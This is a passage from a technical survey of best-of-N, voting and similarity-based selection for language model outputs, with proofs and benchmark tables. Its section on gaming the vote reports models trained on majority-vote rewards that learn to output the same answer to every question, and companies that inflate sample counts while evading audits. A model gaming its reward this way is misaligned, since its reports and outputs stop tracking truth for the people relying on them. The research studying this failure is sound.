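| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 50.0–56.7% |

The rule beat majority voting on MATH-500 by at most five problems, and only with the best of five thresholds, which was picked using the test problems. At the lowest threshold, it did slightly worse than majority voting. On AIME, a contest with 30 problems, the two highest thresholds did worse than top-score selection, perhaps because they removed rare correct answers.

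"Top score" also has an unusual meaning here, which is picking the answer with the highest average score. This rule favours answers that occur only once and happen to get a high score. With 500 samples, a threshold of 0.3 percent removes only the answers that occur once, and this alone raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 83.6 to 86.0 percent. The comparison doesn't include a score-weighted vote, which might have produced much of the same gain.

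### How many samples a correct verifier saves

If the evaluator always gives the correct answer the highest score, top-score selection needs far fewer samples than voting. A separate research group, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, compared the two for a positive vote margin Δ. To be right with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

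$$N=\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}\ \text{ for voting},\qquad N=\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{\Delta}\ \text{ for top-score selection}$$

For 95 percent reliability with a margin of 0.1, about 600 samples are enough for voting and about 60 for top-score selection. With a margin of 0.01, the numbers rise to about 60,000 and 600. Cases have also been constructed in which voting needs at least 1/Δ² samples and top-score selection at least 1/Δ, where Δ is the margin.

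With a correct verifier, top-score selection only needs the correct answer to appear once, so it works even when the margin is negative. The correct answer's probability is at least Δ and often much higher. When the correct answer has probability 0.40 and its rival 0.39, six samples contain the correct answer 95 percent of the time, while a vote needs about 21,000 samples to be that reliable.

The researchers suggest that this explains why best-of-N often beats voting on reasoning tasks, but the theorem does not cover evaluators that make mistakes. They justify assuming a perfect score by noting that the model's own answer probabilities would provide one when the margin is positive. However, a developer would have to estimate those probabilities by counting answers, which is what voting does.

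### Measuring by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that these theorems measure quality by a number that nobody observes for dialogue or creative writing. Judges only compare pairs of responses, and most evaluators learn from such pairs. They therefore use the *win rate*, the probability that the returned response is better than a fresh sample from the model, with ties counting half. They measure the evaluator by its *pairwise error* $\varepsilon_{pw}$, the share of random pairs that it orders wrongly. A pair counts as half an error if either the scores or the true qualities tie, but not both.

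The same mistake can be large on one measure and small on the other. Suppose 99 percent of responses have a quality spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.52, and 1 percent are excellent, with a quality of 1. An evaluator orders the ordinary responses perfectly but ranks the excellent ones last. In a large batch, top-score selection then returns a response of quality 0.52, losing 0.48 in quality but only half a percentage point in win rate, because that response still beats nearly all of the ordinary ones. Conversely, if there were no excellent responses, returning the worst response instead of the best would lose only 0.02 in quality but almost the entire win rate.

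The earlier proofs that top-score selection is suboptimal rely on rare responses of very high value, and such responses hardly affect the win rate. For regret measured by win rate, Sriraman and Block prove an upper bound, up to a constant factor, of

$$N\varepsilon_{pw}\log\frac1{\varepsilon_{pw}}+E_M,\qquad E_M=\sum_y\max\big(0,\ \pi^*(y)-M\,P(y)\big)$$

with M = N/log(1/$\varepsilon_{pw}$). The quantity $E_M$ is the part of the target's probability that exceeds M times the model's. If the target is a single answer with probability 1/C, it is zero once M reaches C. They also prove that no rule can guarantee less than the smallest value of $M\varepsilon_{pw}+E_M$ over all M, up to a constant factor. Top-score selection with a well-chosen N is therefore within a logarithm of the best possible.

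Top-score selection still degrades when N is too large. Suppose an evaluator ranks all responses correctly, except that it puts the worst 1 percent first. It misorders only about 2 percent of pairs, but the win rate of top-score selection peaks at 82 percent near N = 10 and falls to 37 percent at N = 100.

On questions with only right and wrong answers, the win rate rises by half a point for every point of accuracy, so the two measures of quality rank rules identically. But the pairwise error works poorly on these questions, because at least half of all random pairs are two right responses or two wrong ones, whose true qualities tie. An evaluator that never gives tied scores therefore has a pairwise error of at least 25 percent, even if it scores every right response above every wrong one, so the bound becomes useless.

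Sriraman and Block also extend their results to win rates against another model, such as a strong commercial one. The bound then grows by a factor of L, the largest ratio of any response's probability under the other model to its probability under the developer's own. L could be enormous for long responses. Sriraman and Block themselves raise this objection to the assumption under which Huang and colleagues found top-score selection near-optimal.

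### Preferences that form a cycle

Both measures assume that responses have a consistent order from worst to best, but a group's preferences may not have one. Two thirds of people might prefer summary A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, even if each person's own ranking is consistent. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) addresses this case with an evaluator that estimates how many people would prefer one response to another. If a rule always returns the same summary, there is another that two thirds of people prefer. If it returns each summary a third of the time, people prefer no single summary to the rule's choice more than half the time.

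Their rule draws N samples, has the evaluator compare every pair, and computes the mixture of samples that is hardest to beat. This mixture is a Nash equilibrium, which earlier work had linked to maximal lotteries, a voting method that also picks a winner at random. They measure a mixture by its *duality gap*, which is 1/3 for any single summary in the example and 0 for the even mixture.

For a large enough batch, the gap is at most 3εC, where ε² is now the mean squared error on pairs. No rule can improve on this order. C replaces the earlier $\sqrt C$ because both responses in a pair can be rare. But C now has to cover every response the model could write, so it equals 1 divided by the probability of the least likely one. For long texts, C is so large that the guarantee has little practical meaning.

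### Distrusting unusual high scores

Best-of-Majority applies *pessimism*, the reinforcement learning principle of assuming the worst where there is little evidence. An evaluator has usually been trained on few examples of the responses that a model rarely generates, so a high score for such a response is less reliable. Other rules apply the same principle without counting answers, so they also work on open-ended text.

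Huang, Block and colleagues maximise the average score minus a penalty for departing from the model's usual output. If γ sets the strength of the penalty, the best solution multiplies the model's probability for each response by

$$w(y)=\frac{\max(0,\ r(y)-\lambda)}{\gamma}$$

where λ is a cutoff that makes the weights average 1. The rule estimates λ from the batch. It then goes through the samples, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. This is *rejection sampling*. If it accepts none, it returns one further sample.

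In the ten-sample example from the first section, γ = 0.16 puts the cutoff at 0.40. The correct answer A then has a 56 percent chance of selection, C has 34 percent and B has 9 percent. Soft best-of-N gave A at most 44 percent. The weights rise only linearly above the cutoff, so no response becomes more than about 1/γ times as likely as before, however large N is.

Up to a constant factor, the regret is at most

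$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\gamma C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\gamma}$$

Setting γ to $\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ makes all three terms equal, so the rule matches the floor even when quality comes in degrees. In our example γ would be 0.0063, and the rule would need a few times 160 samples. A developer rarely knows ε or C, so in practice they have to tune γ on labelled examples.

The measured gains were less clear. With the small model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples, the pessimistic rule beat top-score selection in 8 of 12 combinations of test and evaluator, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. With the weakest evaluator on GSM8K, the pessimistic rule raised the model's ordinary accuracy by 0.9 percent, while top-score selection lowered it by 5.6 percent. The comparison favours the pessimistic rule, because the researchers tuned γ but kept N at 8,192 for top-score selection. They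 suspect the rule's advantage doesn't show on right-or-wrong tests, since top-score selection is already near-optimal there.

Sriraman and Block prove that, even with the best γ, this rule can do arbitrarily worse than their own when the aim is a high win rate. This may be because the rule depends on the size of score differences. For example, if a perfect evaluator's scores all lie between 0.50 and 0.52 and γ is 0.1, the weights range only from 0.9 to 1.1. The rule then wins 52 percent of comparisons, while choosing the top-scoring sample from a large batch wins nearly all of them.

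Their alternative uses only the ranks of the scores, drawing N samples and returning one at random from the N/M that score highest. Up to constant factors, its regret in win rate is at most $M\varepsilon_{pw}+E_M+1/N$, so extra samples no longer weaken the guarantee. In the example where the evaluator ranks the worst 1 percent first, drawing from the top tenth of a large batch gives a win rate of 86 percent, slightly above the best that top-score selection achieves at any N. The developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect plain top-score selection to remain more popular where a drop in win rate at large N is not a concern.

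Hsu and colleagues point out that bounds based mainly on C don't account for how the scores are distributed. When very few samples score near the maximum, Huang and colleagues' linear weights may not favor high scores strongly enough to find the best samples.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, also find the linear weights too conservative in practice, and instead lower the scores of individual responses. Their method, called caution, trains a small network without labels to predict the evaluator's internal activations on the language model's ordinary responses. The network predicts poorly on responses unlike those it trained on, so its error measures how unusual a response is. The rule subtracts a multiple of this error from each response's score and returns the response with the highest result.

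The network was trained on GSM8K questions and tested with up to 512 samples from Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives accuracy at the best number of samples, N, and then at N = 512. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of varied reasoning tasks.

| Test | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
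| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, subtracting the penalty removed most of the fall. On the two harder tests, ignoring the evaluator's score and choosing the most typical response worked best. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In an example that Yu and colleagues analyse, the evaluator's score was higher for a long, wrong solution that didn't put its answer in the required form, while the penalty was smaller for a short, correct one that did.

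Larger versions of the network fitted the activations more closely but gave lower accuracy, probably because they also predicted unusual responses well. Yu and colleagues' proof that caution beats top-score selection covers only a simplified model with linear rewards. The penalty does not correct errors on typical responses, so caution will not detect a mistake that a model makes often and the evaluator rewards.

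## What can be counted when no two responses are the same?

Voting counts matching answers. Essays, conversational replies and computer programs rarely match word for word, so all the responses would tie with one vote each. Developers therefore group programs that behave alike, ask a model which response agrees best with the rest, or measure how similar the responses are. Each of these methods reintroduces a step that can err, much as an evaluator can.

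### Programs that do the same thing

Two programs can look different and still do the same job. Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, ran every sampled program on the same test inputs and treated two programs as equal if all their outputs matched. Their rule returns the program that matches the most others. The rule needs valid inputs but not the correct outputs. On Spider, a set of questions to translate into database queries, single samples from OpenAI's Codex model were right 48.5 percent of the time. Choosing among 25 samples with this rule raised that to 63.6 percent.

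*UCoder* (2025) states the assumption that correct programs give identical outputs while incorrect ones fail in different ways. This does not hold when many programs share a bug. It also does not hold when a task, such as finding any route through a maze, has several correct outputs, because correct programs can then give different ones.

The grouping also depends on the test inputs. A program that checks whether a number is prime by trying only the divisors below its square root goes wrong only on squares of primes. The inputs 7, 10 and 15 would therefore group it with a correct program, while 9 would separate them.

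In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) measured how much the inputs matter for three Gemini models on Python problems. For each problem, they grouped 100 programs by their outputs, counting the type of any error as an output. They then returned a program from the largest group, preferring groups whose programs ran without errors.

| Source of the test inputs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
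|---|---|---|---|
| A model lists kinds of input, then gives examples of each | 99.3% | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| A model writes inputs directly | 97.8% | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Random inputs | 94.2% | 89.4% | 93.9% |
| Examples in the task description | 95.0% | 86.6% | 90.9% |

For a given model and source of inputs, switching to Shi and colleagues' rule or to a weighted vote changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Changing the inputs changed accuracy by up to 11.3 points.

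Jiang and colleagues also report that the rules based on running code beat a majority vote by 18 to 52 points. But that majority vote was a weak baseline because it discarded every program that failed on even one generated input. Another vote, which grouped programs by their structure after renaming the variables and didn't require running them, came within about 3 points of the best rule in the three cases they tried.

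On MBPP+, the larger of the two test sets, returning the first program with valid syntax worked about as well as choosing from the largest group. The largest group did better in two of nine comparisons, worse in five and equally well in two. The two methods performed similarly because the largest group typically held 38 to 48 of the 50 programs. Over both test sets, choosing from the largest group missed an available correct program 119 times, on only 52 different problems. In these cases the vote failed for the usual reason that the correct behaviour was not the most common one.

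Selection matters more on harder problems. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) combined grouping by behaviour with a tournament judged by a language model. With thousands of candidate programs per subtask, the open model gpt-oss-120b reached gold-medal level at the International Olympiad in Informatics. *CoSPlay* (2026) also combines scores and counting, but in the opposite order to Best-of-Majority. It first keeps the programs that pass the most model-written tests, then finds the largest group among them.

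### Asking a model which response agrees with the rest

Unlike code, a summary or an essay can't be run. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the responses into one prompt and asked the language model to pick the most consistent one. They expected this to be easier than judging which response is best.

With eight samples, *universal self-consistency* nearly matched a majority vote on tasks where both were possible. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2 percent with universal self-consistency and 90.4 percent with a majority vote. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, universal self-consistency raised the share of answers that another model judged truthful from 62.9 percent for a random sample to 67.7 percent.

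Doubling the samples to 16 lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model handles long prompts poorly and miscounts. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) reports a similar pattern for programs written by Llama 3.1 8B. Universal self-consistency raised accuracy from 66.0 percent with one sample to 70.0 percent with eight, but accuracy fell to 67.5 percent with 128. The test had only 164 problems, so the decline is about four problems.

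For summaries of government reports, asking the model to pick the most detailed response worked better than asking it to pick the most consistent one. Word overlap with an expert's summary rose from 40.2 to 42.4 on a 100-point scale. But asking for detail makes the model an ordinary evaluator, subject to any preference it has for length.

### Average similarity

*Minimum Bayes risk decoding* is older than large language models and comes from speech recognition and machine translation. If s(y, y′) measures how similar two responses are, the rule returns the response with the highest average similarity to the batch:

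$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y_i}\ \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}s(y_i,y_j)$$

The "risk" is the error we would expect if the ideal response were one of the model's own, picked at random. Maximising average similarity minimises that error.

Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, point out that majority vote is a special case. Set s to 1 when two responses have the same final answer and to 0 otherwise. The sum then counts the samples that share response i's answer, so the average is that answer's share of the vote:

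$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_i=a_j]=\frac{\text{votes for }a_i}{N}$$

The response with the highest average match gives the most common answer. If we multiply each match by the score $r_j$, the same formula gives the score-weighted vote. Shi and colleagues' rule for programs is another special case, in which two programs match if they produce the same outputs.

Suppose a model writes four summaries of a news article. Summaries A, B and C describe the main event in different words, while D is a long account of a side issue.

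| | A | B | C | D | Average similarity | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | **0.675** | 0.60 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.650 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.400 | **0.90** |

Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns B. Top-score selection returns D, perhaps because the evaluator gives long summaries higher scores. But D would come last on similarity even if it were the only summary that got the story right.

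The similarity measure can be a word-overlap formula, a trained network or a language-model judge. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) had a judge rate each response using the others as reference answers. This worked better than best-of-N with judges that saw no reference.

Ontalvilla and colleagues grouped responses with similar *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and returned the response nearest the centre of the largest group. With 256 samples, this raised Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 from 52.8 to 63.9 percent. The grouping added little, since taking the response nearest the centre of the whole batch worked almost as well. Comparing only the final answers worked better than comparing whole solutions, probably because embeddings also depend on wording and the order of steps.

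### Adding similarity to the score

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, combine average similarity with the evaluator's score. Their *regularized best-of-N* returns

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y_i}\ \Big(r_i+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s(y_i,y_j)\Big)$$

The weight η, which their paper calls β, sets how much similarity counts. At η = 0 the rule is top-score selection, and for very large η it is minimum Bayes risk decoding. In the example, D wins if η is below 0.8, C wins between 0.8 and 4, and B wins above 4. C does well on both score and typicality, though it ranks first on neither.

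Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, interpret the extra term as protection against the worst case, which makes the rule similar to pessimistic selection. A simplified version of the argument assumes that similar responses have similar scoring errors, with the errors of any two responses differing by at most η × (1 − s). The evaluator can then overrate a response, relative to its average error on the batch, by at most η times the response's average dissimilarity to the batch. Subtracting that amount from the score gives a lower bound on quality, up to a constant, and the rule picks the response with the highest bound.

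Ichihara and colleagues did not check whether real evaluators meet their conditions. A bias toward length would violate this assumption if the similarity measure ignored length.

They tested the rule on 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and treated the scores of a stronger evaluator, Eurus, as the true quality. The table gives win rates against top-score selection on 1,000 prompts about harmlessness. The second column gives the rank correlation between each evaluator's scores and those of Eurus.

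| Evaluator | Correlation with Eurus | Random response | Similarity alone | Score plus similarity | Score with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7% | 57.4% | 62.2% | 54.8% |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3% | 50.7% | 57.1% | 54.2% |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| OASST | 0.37 | 26.7% | 40.8% | 52.1% | 52.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1% | 14.8% | 49.9% | 51.6% |

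The two clear gains came with evaluators that were nearly useless on these prompts. With SHP-Large, a random response beat the top-scoring one slightly more than half the time. With the best evaluator, adding similarity made no difference. On two other sets of prompts, about helpfulness and general instructions, the combined rule won 49.0 to 52.5 percent of comparisons.

The last column shows a much simpler rule, which subtracts a penalty from the scores of short responses. Across all three sets of prompts, this rule beat top-score selection in 12 of 15 cases, while adding similarity did so in 10. Much of the benefit may therefore come from correcting the length of the chosen responses. Or Eurus may be biased towards long responses, which would make the length rule look better than it is. Ichihara and colleagues had no human judges who could settle which explanation is right.

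Regularized best-of-N also needs tuning. The best η in Jinnai and colleagues' experiments ranged from 0.05 to 20, no doubt partly because the evaluators score on different scales. About ten prompts with known quality were enough to find a good value. Comparing 128 responses took 2 seconds, while generating them took 134.

### Errors in the similarity measure

Choosing the response most similar to the others can overoptimize the similarity measure, just as top-score selection can overoptimize an evaluator. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) selected German translations from 256 candidates, using the neural quality metric COMET as the similarity measure. The COMET score of the chosen translations rose by 8.0 points, while BLEU, which counts matching phrases, fell by 0.5. The other four metrics rose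 by 0.5 to 4.9 points, so the translations may well have improved, though by less than the rise in COMET would indicate.

Checking with a different metric is not a reliable safeguard. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared neural metrics with human ratings. The metrics overrated translations selected by minimum Bayes risk decoding, even when a different neural metric was used for the selection, so they evidently share errors. People gave higher ratings to translations selected using several metrics together.

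A second problem arises when good responses come in several kinds. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps failing. The prompt asks for either repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Minimum Bayes risk decoding chose a response that mixed the two.

When partial similarity counts, one unusual response can beat many that match each other. Suppose three responses give steps, three are emails, and one is a mixture. Similarity is 0.8 within a kind, 0.1 between steps and emails, and 0.6 between the mixture and everything else. Counting each response's similarity of 1 to itself, the mixture averages 0.66 and every other response 0.50, so the mixture wins. It also wins in a very large batch that still has only one mixture, where the averages approach 0.60 and 0.45. A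 majority vote would never let one unusual sample beat hundreds of matching ones. A bland response that loosely resembles all the others can win in the same way as the mixture.

If we ignored every similarity below 0.7, the mixture's average would fall to 0.14 and the others' to 0.37. Eikema and colleagues tested a cutoff and two other ways of making the measure sensitive to the kind of response. These methods raised the win rate against GPT-4o on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, by up to 13.7 points.

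No such adjustment helps when most responses contain the same mistake. If seven of ten summaries give the same wrong date, a measure that is sensitive to dates favours the wrong one, while a less sensitive measure gives right and wrong dates nearly equal credit. Bertsch and colleagues cite earlier work in which selecting translations with COMET increased errors in names and numbers because the metric was not sensitive enough to them.

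## Can the vote itself be gamed?

If an evaluator overrates 1 percent of a model's samples, the vote barely changes, because those samples cast only about 1 percent of the votes. But that share can grow if the source of the samples or scores adapts to the selection rule. Unlike accidental errors, which don't depend on the rule, the errors from an adaptive source tend to be the ones the rule handles worst. Training can push a model toward whatever wins votes, a company that charges per sample can profit from a vote that uses more samples, and a contributor with a stake in the result can exaggerate scores or submit copies.

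### Agreement as a reward

Developers can train a model on its own votes. For each question, the model writes a batch of samples, and the most common answer becomes the label. Reinforcement learning then makes samples that match the label more likely. This method needs no answer key, but it rewards agreement, which is only a proxy for being right.

On a single question, the reward favours the answer that is already most likely. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.4 and a wrong one has 0.6, and each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer. After five rounds, the wrong answer has probability 0.98. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this kind of training, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1, whether it is right or wrong.

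An even easier way to earn the reward is to give the same answer to every question. A model that answers 0 to everything earns an average of 1 because its samples always agree, while a model that gives the correct answer in 80 percent of its samples on every question earns 0.8. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that repeating one answer is an optimal strategy under this reward.

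They also observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 competition problems, using its own majority answers as labels. At first, its accuracy on other tests rose about as fast as when it was trained with an answer key. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

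*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions. One question asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, and the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams. The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel slowed by friction, and the model derived the right formula. In both cases it then gave 0 as its final answer and earned the full reward, because 0 was also the final answer in the other samples in the batch. Two examples can't show how common this was, but the model could evidently still do the reasoning. It need not have intended to cheat, since training strengthens whatever earned a reward before.

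### Why training on votes can still work

Despite this, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains from the same kind of reward. The table gives the accuracy of a single sample before and after training.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% → 40.2% | 4.6% → 10.0% |
| AMC | 35.6% → 68.1% | 23.3% → 32.3% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% → 83.4% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
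| GPQA | 29.1% → 27.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

Each model was trained on the test questions, without the answers. Before training, a majority vote over 64 samples from the Qwen model was right on 66.4 percent of MATH-500, so the trained model did more than learn its old majority answers.

Zuo and colleagues argue that a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose one of ten samples is correct, two share a wrong answer, and the other seven each give a different wrong one. The vote picks the shared wrong answer as the label, but those seven samples still correctly get no reward, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37 percent of the labels were correct, but 92 percent of the rewards were.

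That figure is less reassuring than it sounds. In this example, 70 percent of the rewards are right, but both samples that earn a reward are wrong, and the correct one earns nothing. The rewards for this question push the model toward the wrong answer, so the improvement must come from something other than those rewards.

Training on a wrong majority answer can still make the correct answer more likely. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trace this to the other questions in the batch. Each training step adds up the updates from many questions and applies the sum to the whole model. In their measurements, a question's own signal accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. By a first-order estimate, the combined update still made correct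 answers more likely on 82 percent of them.

The wrong labels cancel if they push the model in unrelated directions. Let ε be the share of questions with wrong labels and n the number of questions in the batch. Let $\rho_g$ be the average cosine between the changes that correct labels would cause on two different questions, and $\rho_e$ the same for the errors. If all these changes are about equally large, the misdirected part of the update, relative to the correct update, has size

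$$R=\sqrt{\varepsilon\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon n-1)\rho_e}{1+(n-1)\rho_g}}$$

With ε = 0.3 and $\rho_g$ = 0.02, close to its measured value, R is 22 percent for 256 questions and 4 percent for 10,000 if the errors are unrelated across questions. If the errors are as closely aligned as the correct changes, R stays at 30 percent or more no matter how large the batch gets.

In one test, randomly flipping about 20 percent of the correctness labels did not change the expected direction of the update. Flipping the same share according to response length reduced the update's cosine with the correct direction to 0.29. Flipping about 30 percent by length made the update point slightly away from the correct direction.

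Correct labels still worked better than vote labels. After 20 training steps, the accuracy of a vote over 64 samples on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with vote labels and to 84.5 percent with correct labels. Single-sample accuracy rose by 23.7 points with vote labels and 26.2 points with correct labels, so training on vote labels improved individual samples much more than it improved the vote.

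These gains don't contradict the collapse. Always answering 0 is an extreme form of shared error because it earns a reward on every question, but the model has to learn that habit first. Twenty steps are far fewer than the 400 or more that came before the collapse. Zuo and colleagues also used small sets of questions, and Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. For nearly every question, the model's samples came to agree on an answer, so they all earned the same reward and there was nothing left to reinforce. The researchers suspect that a steady supply of new questions drives a model toward giving the same answer to every question.

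The outcome also depends on the model and the test. Rahman and colleagues trained models on up to 1,024 questions and tested them on others, and only a Qwen model specialised in mathematics kept its gains. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse, although it had gained 17.7 points on MATH-500 in the TTRL experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that the TTRL experiments trained and tested on the same questions. A Llama base model benefited from vote rewards after the researchers had trained it on written-out reasoning, and it benefited more with extra mathematical pretraining.

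### Keeping the reward tied to the truth

A small set of problems with known answers helps a great deal in deciding when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 percent of their problems for this purpose and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same time.

Another approach was to take all the labels from the original model and keep them fixed. Training was then stable and reached about the same accuracy. With fixed labels, a model that always answers 0 earns a reward only where the stored label is 0. However, the original model's mistakes stay in the labels, and Wilson and colleagues found that such labels delivered far less of the correct update than fresh votes did. Training only on the easiest third of the problems, as judged by how strongly the samples agreed, also prevented the collapse through three passes over the data.

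*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that performance declined sharply when three Qwen models were trained with majority-vote rewards, while training with a method that also uses rephrased questions stayed stable. A model that gives the same answer to every question would also agree with itself across rephrasings, so the method may make this collapse harder to reach without removing the incentive for it.

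Other methods rely on how strongly the samples agree. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong, and adds negative labels to rule out other answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, make smaller updates on questions where the vote is split. Their method matched or beat the best competing one in 24 of 30 comparisons. It reduces the harm from small samples but does not correct a confident wrong majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds outside evidence by checking answers with a tool, to keep a popular wrong answer from gaining votes round after round.

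### Charging for extra votes

Someone can also game a vote for money, without caring which answer wins. In *Strategic Self-Consistency*, Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) consider a company that charges users for each sample it draws from a model. To save money on easy questions, the company samples only until one answer is far enough ahead. It publishes this stopping rule and shows the user every sample. The company has a reason to game the vote because it is paid for samples that the vote didn't need.

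In their main experiments, sampling stops when

$$\frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} q^{s_1}(1-q)^{s_2}\,dq}{\int_0^1 q^{s_1}(1-q)^{s_2}\,dq}\ \ge\ 0.95$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up. The left side estimates how likely it is that the leader really is the more probable of the two. Four matching votes are enough to stop. With one vote against, the leader needs six, so the user pays for seven samples instead of four. Disagreement is therefore worth money to the company. The researchers show that a dishonest company can keep sampling after it should have stopped and present the record so that every sample appears necessary. All the extra samples are genuine, which makes the practice hard to detect.

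The company gains little when the model strongly favours one answer, because votes for other answers are then rare. For questions with two possible answers, the researchers derive a minimum for the average number of extra samples when nobody audits the company. After four matching votes, this minimum is 0.14 extra samples if the model favours the leading answer 90 to 10, and 1.6 if the split is 60 to 40. In simulations, the actual numbers were well above the minimum. When the correct answer is one of the top two, the gap between them equals the size of the vote margin, so the company can overcharge most on questions with a small margin.

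The stopping rule also limits how the company can game the vote. A user can check that the record does not meet the rule before the last sample. For the main class of rules in the paper, the leader must also finish at least two votes ahead and receive the last vote.

With Llama-3.2-3B on AIME problems, the simulated company added a median of 5 samples per question but an average of 101, so a few questions accounted for most of the overcharging. On GSM8K, the median was 0 and the average was 13.5. These figures assume an auditor who divides the record's probability under dishonest sampling by its probability under honest sampling, and flags the record if the ratio reaches 10. The company can calculate the same ratio and stop just before it reaches 10. A similar strategy worked when the company used top-score selection and stopped at the first score above a target.

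Auditors can do better by combining many questions, because the ratios multiply. If each record is 1.3 times as probable under dishonest sampling, nine records are enough to pass the threshold of 10. A company that expects this has to overcharge less often or by smaller amounts. Secure hardware or cryptographic proofs could also confirm that the company followed the rule, though this is harder if the company keeps its model secret. Fixing N in advance would remove this opportunity to overcharge, but it would waste samples on easy questions. The researchers show that the practice is feasible but give no evidence that any company does it.

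### Exaggerated scores

When the response with the highest total score wins, an evaluator gains influence by giving extreme scores. Suppose five evaluators score two responses. Four of them give the first response 0.6 and the second 0.5, while the fifth gives them 0.5 and 0.7. The first response wins by 2.9 to 2.7. If the fifth evaluator changes its scores to 0 and 1, the second response wins by 3.0 to 2.4.

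Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed *majority judgment*, an election method that compares candidates by their median grade. In this example the medians are 0.6 and 0.5 both before and after the exaggeration, because the fifth evaluator's score for the second response was already above the median and raising it further doesn't change the middle score.

Medians don't prevent all manipulation, because a voter whose honest grade for a favourite is below the favourite's median can still raise that median by exaggerating. But Balinski and Laraki showed that a voter who prefers the trailing candidate cannot both raise that candidate's median and lower the leader's. A voter can raise the trailing candidate's median only if their honest grade for that candidate is at or below it, and can lower the leader's median only if their honest grade for the leader is at or above it. Since the leader's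 median is higher, a voter who could do both would honestly grade the leader higher.

Medians are useful for combining several evaluators' scores of one sample, but they are a poor replacement for a vote among samples. In the ten-sample example, the median score is 0.625 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.95 for C, so C would win even though only one sample gave that answer. If we count each sample as a score of 0 for the answers it doesn't give, the medians are 0 for A and C and 0.15 for B, so B, the wrong answer, would win.

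A cap on scores works better there. With exponential weights and β = 5, C beat A by 115.6 to 94.6. Capping every score at 0.70 lowers C's weight to 33, and A wins. The cap would do harm if C were correct, and it doesn't stop someone from submitting C many times.

### Copies and clones

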